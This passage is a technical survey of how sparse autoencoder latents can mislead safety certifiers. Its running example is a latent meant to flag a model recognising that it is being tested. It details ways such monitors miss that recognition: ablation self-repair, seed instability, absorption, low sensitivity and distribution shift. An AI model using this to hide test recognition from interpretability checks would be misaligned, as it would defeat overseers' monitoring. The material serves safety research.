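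An SAE latent can have the same fault if it reads along a direction that later layers ignore and writes along one that they can use. The risk is lower for SAEs on the residual stream, because everything that earlier components send to later ones at the same token passes through it. Makelov and colleagues could check their residual-stream direction thoroughly because earlier research had identified the heads that use it. Nobody has identified the components that use L, so a certifier could show that swapping L changes refusals but would have much weaker evidence that the unmodified model relies on L.

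### Causes that survive removal

Removal can also hide a real cause, as in the small network with two copies of a test cue. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the researchers disabled an attention layer that mattered for recalling a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more and partly made up for the loss. The model's training had not involved randomly disabling components, so that obvious explanation for the backups does not apply.

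Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation for apparent repair that doesn't require a backup to switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Many later neurons already counteracted these neurons in the normal model. When the researchers weakened the signal from the one or two main neurons, the later neurons counteracted it less, which looked like repair.

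To show this, they varied the size of the edit. If a core neuron has value a on a prompt and a′ on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, they set it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the prompts, and at −1 it takes the other prompt's value. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the answer varied almost linearly with λ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well.

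This explains why setting a component to zero can be a poor test. If L has a value of 3 with signs of a test and 0 without them, zeroing it is the same as a swap. If the values are 3 and 1, zeroing it corresponds to λ = −2, well beyond the difference between the two transcripts. A certifier who tries several values of λ can see whether the effect grows steadily. But an effect may still be small because later components offset a large direct contribution. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output was linked to words about truth and falsehood, so the share that opposes the core may differ elsewhere.

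SAE latents are also redundant with one another. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found in a preliminary check that removing a single latent rarely changed behaviour known to be tied to it, and added to latents instead. Adding to them avoids the redundancy problem, but it can't distinguish a route the model uses from a dormant one.

Removing several latents together is often a better test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine latents at the last token of a prompt reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that changing single units affected predictions by less than 0.001 nats (units of log-probability), so it recommends removing a feature's direction from everything that carries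 it. If the developer tests L as part of a group, the certificate has to name the whole group, because the result doesn't show that L matters by itself.

### Why a good predictor can have little effect

Teams usually find a latent such as L by looking for one whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Data from ordinary prompts therefore can't show which coordinate the output depends on.

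The model's gradients supply the missing information. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. For a small edit, the expected effect is therefore

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

Guo and colleagues compared α with the effect implied by a linear probe in four model-SAE pairs, using edits that kept the reconstruction error. The tasks included factual recall and simple arithmetic. For latents selected by a standard discovery method, the median size of α was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's prediction, depending on the model. When removing a single latent changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes did so in 17 to 35%.

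The probes scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. These probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens. Probes that read all the tokens avoided most of these cases but still overestimated the effects overall.

Gradient estimates remained useful for edits as large as a latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that size they were off by more than half in most cases. A certifier could use them to choose promising latents with little compute, then measure the effects of real edits on new transcripts.

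### Latents that can be pushed but never fire

A latent can also pass an intervention test and still be useless for monitoring. Bal showed this in his toy network, where some latents matched two opposite features but fired for only one of them.

Removing such a latent when only the other feature was present did nothing, because its value was already zero. But when Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the other feature's output rose 310 times as much as the remaining outputs moved on average. The latent could therefore control that feature's output even though it didn't activate when only that feature was present.

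It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Bal's first count of 17 silent latents in a degraded SAE included matches below his own threshold of 0.90. In a later run with stricter numerical settings, 18 matches passed the threshold, and three of those latents never fired. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a matching latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. With only seven matches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 58%.

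Checking whether a latent fires when its feature is present takes almost no effort, and Bal recommends doing it before any intervention. For L, the check requires transcripts in which the model is known to have recognised a test. If the developer skips it and shows only that activating L makes the model more cautious, L could still have been inactive throughout an evaluation that the model recognised as a test.

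## Checking that the same features come back

The developer's latent L comes from a single training run, which started from one set of random numbers. If a second run on the same activations starts from different random numbers and produces nothing like L, the sentence in the safety report may reflect the first set of random numbers more than the model. A certifier can check this by retraining the SAE, without a list of true features.

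### The retraining test

The test has four steps:

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Match the latents. Their order is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run has no link to latent 500 in another. For each latent in one SAE, find the latent in each of the other SAEs whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Count the latent as returning in a run if that similarity is at least 0.7, the usual threshold.
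4. Divide the number of returns by the number of other runs. The result is the latent's reappearance rate.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.14. But 0.7 allows an angle of 46° between matched latents, so they aren't necessarily identical. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether matched latents behave alike, using SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M. Latents that returned in every run fired on nearly the same tokens as their matches (median correlation 0.90), but their firing was almost unrelated to that of the second-best match (0.03 or less). This doesn't show that matched latents have the same effect on the model, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues point out.

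A few retrainings establish little about any one latent. If a latent returns in all n retrainings, its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This upper bound is 78% after two retrainings, 31% after eight and 5% after 59. Most studies report averages over thousands of latents, which need far fewer retrainings.

### Two estimates that seem to conflict

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reappearance rate of about 75% across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. Both figures estimate the chance that a latent from one run has a match in another.

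| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Source of activations | Feedforward layer | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | about 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| What has to match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Latents that return, on average | 30% | 42% | 75% |

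Both studies used a threshold of 0.7, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap. The pairing method doesn't explain it either. Paulo and Belrose gave each latent its own partner, while Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share one, but both teams found that this choice made almost no difference.

Model and dictionary size probably explain only part of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, and at a middle layer 57% of the latents returned in at least 95% of runs. That is more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in any one other run. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the source of the activations, the training text and whether encoder directions had to match too, a requirement that can only lower the count. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so a certificate that quotes a reappearance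 rate has to state all of them.

Latents also vary widely around the average. In GPT-2, 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of runs, and 10% returned in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a label score of 0.87, but its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a latent can be meaningful even if it doesn't return, and any single run will miss some meaningful latents.

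In all three studies, every run used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, so a developer who also reshuffled the data might find fewer matches. Comparisons between public SAEs can be even more misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities among them may come from the shared seed.

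### Sparsity, dictionary size and training data

The design of the SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | Latents firing | Variance explained | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
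| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents. In this comparison, the designs that reconstruct best tend to be the least stable. A developer who chooses an SAE by explained variance may therefore get one whose latents depend more on the random seed.

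Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse on Pythia-160M. They measured consistency by applying the MCC formula to two learned dictionaries, which gives the average similarity over all latents rather than a count of those above a threshold. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. They also used the settings that made each design most consistent, so the comparison wasn't at equal sparsity.

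Letting more latents fire at once makes TopK SAEs less stable. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents returned in both other runs when 64 fired at once, 56% when 128 did, and 3% when 256 did. At 256, most latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% returned. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse.

The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Gerasimov and colleagues found no general rule. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the share of latents that almost never returned from 22% to 9% at an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at a middle layer of Pythia-160M. If the developer enlarges the SAE, L can also split into several narrower latents, even if the dictionary is stable at each size.

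More training helps features come back, but only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of latents that almost never returned fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. To test how much the amount of distinct data matters, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and matched them to SAEs trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

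| Training tokens | Matched, BatchTopK | Matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of the 500-million-token SAEs. A good result on the predictive tests of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal would therefore not show that an SAE's latents have stopped changing. The 28.9% needs context, because two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds wouldn't match completely either. The comparison may also overstate how closely the smaller runs match the 500-million-token SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values.

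Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data should learn the same directions. Both runs must have the same objective, enough data to estimate it well, and training that finds the best solution. If several solutions tie for best, they must all contain the same features. More data improves the estimate of the objective, but it can't remove a tie between dictionaries with different features.

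### One plane, two sets of latents

Such a tie is easy to construct. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent how much a prompt resembles an exam (horizontal axis) and how artificial it looks (vertical axis). One SAE has four latents that point right, up, left and down. A second SAE has the same four latents turned by 45°. All offsets are zero, so each latent fires at its dot product with the activation, or not at all if the product is negative. For a prompt at (1, 3), the results are:

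| SAE | Latents that fire | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| First | right at 1, up at 3 | (1, 3) |
| Second | up-right at 2.83, up-left at 1.41 | (1, 3) |

Both SAEs rebuild every activation in the plane exactly, with at most two latents. If the activations point evenly in all directions, the average sparsity penalty is also the same, so training doesn't favor either SAE. Both runs recover the plane, but their latents have different meanings. Only the second SAE has a latent that somebody might label "artificial exam".

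Whether the retraining test detects the change depends on the threshold. Each latent is 45° from the nearest latent in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.71, so all four latents count as returning at a threshold of 0.7 and none do at 0.75. In three dimensions, with six latents along the axes, a direction can be as far as 55° from the nearest latent, so the test can detect the change at the usual threshold too.

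Gerasimov and colleagues think that much of the instability in real SAEs arises this way. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run spanned approximately the same subspace as those from another. This supports the explanation, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove that every unstable latent has this cause.

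The subspace in GPT-2 is also very large. By their measure of effective dimension, size-matched sets of unstable latents fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Even a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. Certifying that the whole subspace returns would therefore provide very little evidence about test recognition. A certifier would need a much smaller group of latents around L.

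Individual unstable latents mattered little to GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both reconstruction and predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

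This is reassuring about the average latent but not about L. The damage is averaged over ordinary text, which may seldom prompt a model to recognise a test. Rare latents also return less reliably. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches, compared with 0.96 for those that fired at least 26,700 times per million. A safety team could therefore need a latent that is unstable and has almost no effect on average loss.

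### A certificate for recovered features

In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) looked for a condition that would guarantee the same finding in two dictionaries. They used artificial data, so they knew the true features. A feature's score is the highest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any latent's direction. The feature counts as recovered if its score reaches a threshold t.

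The threshold has to be high enough that one latent can't count for two features. If the two closest features are an angle θ apart, a latent less than θ/2 from one of them must be more than θ/2 from the other. A threshold above cos(θ/2) therefore rules out double counting. With their 384 features in 100 dimensions, θ was 66°, so the threshold had to exceed 0.84. They used 0.927, which allows an angle of 22° between a latent and a feature. The usual threshold of 0.7 can never give this guarantee, because the features would have to be more than 91° apart and two lines are never more than 90° apart.

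The certificate compares the feature's safety margin with the distance to the nearest latent in the other dictionary. Suppose a latent is 10° from its feature, and the nearest latent in a retrained SAE is 8° from the old latent. The new latent is then at most 18° from the feature, which is within the limit of 22°, so the retrained SAE must also recover the feature. The general condition is

angle(latent, feature) + angle(latent, nearest new latent) ≤ arccos t

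If the nearest new latent were 20° away, the sum would be 30° and the certifier couldn't guarantee anything. The retrained SAE might still recover the feature, because the new latent could lie on the feature's side of the old one.

Tajfar and Tajfar trained SAEs with 1,024 latents from three seeds.

| Seed | Features recovered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.902 |
| 1 | 33.1% | 0.907 |
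| 2 | 21.9% | 0.901 |

The average score differs by at most 0.0054 between seeds, but 55% of the features were recovered in some runs and not in others. The average is just below the threshold of 0.927, so small shifts in score move many features across it in both directions, and these changes mostly cancel out in the totals. Between the first two seeds, for example, 151 features changed status, but the number recovered changed by only 31.

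If each run had recovered its share of features at random, about 59% would have changed status. The runs therefore agreed on which features they recovered only slightly more than they would have by chance. This result may overstate the problem for language models, because the artificial features were all equally common, so there was little reason for some to be easier to learn than others.

The certificates were never wrong in any of the tests, but they didn't certify a single feature as recovered across seeds, or even between two checkpoints of the same run. The nearest latents in the two checkpoints were typically 21 to 22° apart, while the typical margin was only 3 to 4.5°. The certificates confirmed only that some features had not been recovered, which was already plain without a guarantee. The method did better when Tajfar and Tajfar added noise to an artificial dictionary. The condition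 above certified about 97 of the 384 features when the noise turned each latent by about 6°, and 15 when it turned them by about 17°.

A second weakness is that the certifier needs both the true feature and the new dictionary, and anyone who has both can check directly whether the feature came back. The certifier could replace the true feature with a direction obtained in another way, such as a probe for test recognition, because the geometry holds for any fixed direction. The certificate would be much more useful if someone could bound in advance how far retraining the SAE would move its latents. Tajfar and Tajfar leave that problem open.

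### Making the latents more stable

The most promising remedy so far is to pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. They then trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, although the audit of SAEBench showed that such scores can establish little.

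Pooling requires the developer to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number was enough here. The selection also discards latents that rarely recur, which could include a genuine one for test recognition. During the brief training, some latents drifted back to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

Other remedies change how a single SAE learns. Archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models, anchor each direction to examples from the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text. They also tried giving more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little, which made the latents more stable but substantially reduced explained variance.

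A developer who can train only one SAE can still estimate which latents would return in another run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from six statistics of a single SAE, including how often a latent fires and how close it is to its ten nearest neighbours. The classifier had an AUC of 0.87 and worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return, although the researchers had expected crowding to leave more room for rotation. The classifier could help a certifier decide which latents to examine, but an AUC of 0.87 is too low for it to replace retraining when a safety claim depends on a latent.

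### Whether consistency should come first

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of SAEs. If latents change with the seed, other teams can't replicate a finding about them, and somebody has to label every new SAE from scratch. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data, because outsiders can't inspect the data to check the SAE's labels. Checking whether latents reappear can also expose a failure that label scores don't reveal. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but many latents still got high label scores.

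One objection is that consistency may be unattainable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of features. Song and colleagues reply that their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80. They also had a language model rate how alike the labels of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and the least similar pairs scored 1.7. These results are good for most latents, but many could still fail to reappear even with an average similarity of 0.80.

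Others object that researchers can learn a lot from a single run, and that requiring stability could hold back exploration. Song and colleagues accept this for early exploration, but want any claim about safety to rest on measured stability. This division is sensible and matches the distinction between hypotheses and findings in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

Latents can be right even when consistency is low. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The latents matched the true features very well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77) because the spare latents could fit the same features in different ways.

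The verdict matters more to the developer's claim than the latent does. In the example of the plane, the first SAE has no latent for artificial exams, but a rule that combined its "right" and "up" latents could flag the same prompts as the second SAE's single latent. A certifier should therefore retrain the SAE, repeat the whole search for L, set the firing threshold by the same rule, and compare the verdicts on each transcript. The bound for n retrainings then applies to the verdict, so the failure rate could still be as high as 31% after eight identical all-clears.

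### Why a stable latent can still be wrong

All the runs train on the same activations with the same objective, so the same error can recur in every run. For example, if every run on the reasoning problems of Donnelly and colleagues learned a latent for the opening word "Answer", and that latent were mislabeled "test recognition", retraining would not reveal the mistake.

Absorption can also come back with every seed, because the sparsity penalty rewards it. Suppose a model represents "test" along (1, 0) and adds a second feature, "coding exam", along (0, 1). Every coding exam is a test, so the activations are (1, 0) for other tests and (1, 1) for coding exams. Two different pairs of latents can rebuild both activations perfectly:

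| Directions of the two latents | Penalty on other tests | Penalty on coding exams |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | λ | 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | λ | 1.41λ |

The second pair has the lower penalty because it represents a coding exam with a single latent, so training favours it whatever the seed. Its first latent points exactly along the true "test" feature and returns with a similarity of 1, and its label fits every test that isn't a coding exam. But it never fires on a coding exam, and neither will its counterpart in any retrained SAE. To find this gap, the certifier needs transcripts of coding exams that the model is known to have recognised as tests.

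## Finding what the tool misses

An SAE can miss test recognition in three ways. Its dictionary may have no latent for it. The dictionary may have a latent that fails to fire on some occurrences, like the "test" latent that never fires on coding exams. Or the transcripts may differ so much from the SAE's training text that results on that text no longer apply. A certifier has to check for each problem separately, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, a larger dictionary can add missing features, but its latents tend to miss more of the occurrences they should fire on.

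### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the natural place to look for missing features. In the two-dimensional example, the error of (0, −0.87) came entirely from the test feature that the SAE missed. Researchers call this unexplained content "dark matter".

The error of real SAEs is surprisingly structured. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error. For example, if an activation has coordinates (a, b, c) and the dictionary covers only the first two, the error is (0, 0, c), which a linear function predicts perfectly, whereas it could not predict random noise. In public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, linear functions predicted 15 to 72% of the variation in the error. Outside the first and last few layers, they also predicted 70 to 95%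 of the variation in the error's size.

As dictionaries grew, the predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was held constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains features the SAE has not learned yet, and that the unpredictable part may be something even a larger SAE would not learn. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its label scores were about five percentage points lower. These differences fit the theory but are small. Each part damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

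This analysis suggests how much is missing but doesn't identify it. A certifier with labelled transcripts can train a probe to detect test recognition from the error alone. If the probe works, the reconstruction has lost some of that information. Small SAEs can also show where to look, since Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly struggled with the same tokens.

### Why rare features go missing

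If an SAE leaves out a feature that is present in a share p of activations, at strength s, its average squared error rises by about p × s². Omitting a feature present in a thousandth of activations therefore adds a thousand times as much error as omitting an equally strong feature present in a millionth. The rarer feature would have to be about 32 times as strong to add the same error. Because training reduces this error, SAEs in the synthetic tests found mostly common features.

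Peng and colleagues prove a version of this. Under their assumptions about atomic features, a dictionary recovers more of these features as it grows, starting with the most prevalent. In line with this, about 70% of the features in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at every larger size, up to 131,072 latents.

Even very large dictionaries have obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that the SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimates that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and suspects that the rarest may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods. His estimate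 is informal, but it suggests that a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Training on more relevant text can help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a particular field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on clinical text and found that their error was smaller than that of general-purpose SAEs and that less of it was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the predictable part consists largely of missing features. The developer could train an SAE on evaluation transcripts, although this would make superficial signs of a test more frequent in the training data.

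An SAE can also miss a feature because the model spreads it over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for an idealised TopK SAE. If the number of active latents stays fixed, the share of evenly spread variation they capture falls towards zero as the number of directions grows. The SAE still captures a simple cue that has its own direction. If a model represented the opening word "Answer" along one direction and its recognition of a test across hundreds, the SAE would probably capture the word and miss most of the recognition.

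A latent that seems to match a concept doesn't prove that the dictionary covers that concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled properties of images. One rare property was purple underparts in birds, and none of the four images retrieved through its matched latent showed them. The paper also tested the matching on an untrained SAE, whose average F1 rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. A larger dictionary offers more chances for an accidental match, so the certifier should repeat the search on an untrained SAE of the same size.

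### Latents that fail to fire

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a case of splitting in which an SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Such splitting does little harm if the certifier finds both latents. Absorption is harder to deal with because the gaps it leaves follow no obvious pattern.

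The researchers chose first letters because anyone can check the right answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation at the word "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe and picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. In one SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with "S" with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

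A latent for the word "short", number 1085, fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. Removing latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information from a latent that anyone would label "short".

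Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption if it meets three conditions:

- The probe classifies the word correctly, but none of the main latents for the letter fires.
- Another latent has by far the largest effect on the answer.
- That latent points at least slightly along the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. It probably underestimates absorption because it omits cases where several latents share the signal or the main latent fires too weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the removal test with a comparison of directions, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Both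 still need an accurate probe for each concept.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents. Letting more latents fire reduced the misses but caused more false alarms. *C²R* (2026) reports that adding a training penalty to encourage the SAE to use the same latents consistently across inputs considerably reduces splitting and absorption. Peng and colleagues found that some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then came back at larger sizes. That is encouraging, but their tests used embedding models and only three hierarchies, such as places and species.

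Latents can be wrong even when the absorption rate is low. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features. Reconstruction was near-perfect, and no SAE merged the features in the way absorption predicts, but none recovered the full dictionary.

### Measuring how often a latent responds

Sensitivity is the probability that a latent fires when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimate it without needing a label:

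1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including the 10 strongest.
2. Ask a language model to write 10 new passages like them.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Report the share that activates the latent.

They applied this to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents. Most latents did well, but some with good labels had low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

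Poor imitations could have caused these misses, so the researchers had people compare passages without knowing their source. These raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Most of the misses are therefore probably genuine.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the larger ones missed about twice as many passages. Sensitivity also fell as the number of latents grew in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs.

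These averages cover only the latents that were easiest to test. The researchers excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, or that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 79% of latents in the million-latent SAEs. Ten passages are also too few to estimate any one latent's miss rate precisely. A latent that fires on all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

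A more serious limitation is that the new passages imitate text on which the latent already fires. If a "test" latent never fires on coding exams, neither its examples nor the imitations will include any, so its measured sensitivity could be 100% even though it misses every coding exam.

To find such a gap, the certifier has to start from the concept. Anthropic tried this by having Claude rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to a concept, then checking whether the concept's latent fired on the relevant ones. The latents did not match their concepts perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together represented a broad topic. This method would include coding exams, but because it relies on Claude's judgment of the text, it can't detect what the model recognised without any sign in the text.

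### Text unlike the training text

All these measurements can change when an SAE trained on web pages is applied to different text, such as long transcripts of a model using tools. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five kinds of text and found that any two shared only 26 to 59% of their features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied SAEs trained on web text to computer code and found structure in the error that a better dictionary could have captured. The clearest cases involved latents whose meaning changed, responding to formatting or byte-level information in web text but to blank space in code.

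Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain the loss geometrically. Suppose activations on the training text vary along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the dictionary covers only those. If activations on new text vary along the first and third axes, the reconstruction loses everything along the third. The researchers measure the mismatch as

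Δ = ‖P_new − P_dict‖

where each P is the matrix that projects onto the main directions, either of the new activations or of the dictionary. They prove that the extra squared error due to the mismatch lies between γΔ²/2 and βΔ²/2. Here β is the difference between the average squared strengths of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the difference between the weakest main direction and the strongest of the others. If the average squared strengths along the three axes are 4, 0 and 1, then Δ² is 2, γ is 1 and β is 4. The bounds are 1 and 4, and the actual extra error is 1.

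Their remedy uses about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text. It rotates the dictionary towards the main directions of those activations and then refits the latents' output directions. The table shows how much the model's loss changed when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Model and new text | Original SAE | SAE retrained on the new text | Refitted SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
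| GPT-2, recent web text | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2, prompts that induce false answers | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Pythia-1.4B, recent web text | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

Refitting beat retraining in all six cases and took less than three seconds. The gain was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

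Refitting can't fix a false all-clear, however, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. If L didn't activate on a transcript before refitting, it won't activate afterwards. Refitting also changes the direction that L writes, so the certifier has to repeat any tests of what L causes. A small Δ isn't enough for a pass. In one experiment with a transcoder for GPT-2, rotation alone reduced Δ to zero, but a score for how much the most important latents affect the output fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

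A developer can at least try to notice when transcripts fall outside the certificate's scope. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that signals from an SAE can reveal small shifts in prompts that make a language model less accurate. The rate of uncovered passages in Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate is less suitable, because it counts latents absent from the calibration text but not content that has no latent.

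### The arithmetic of absence

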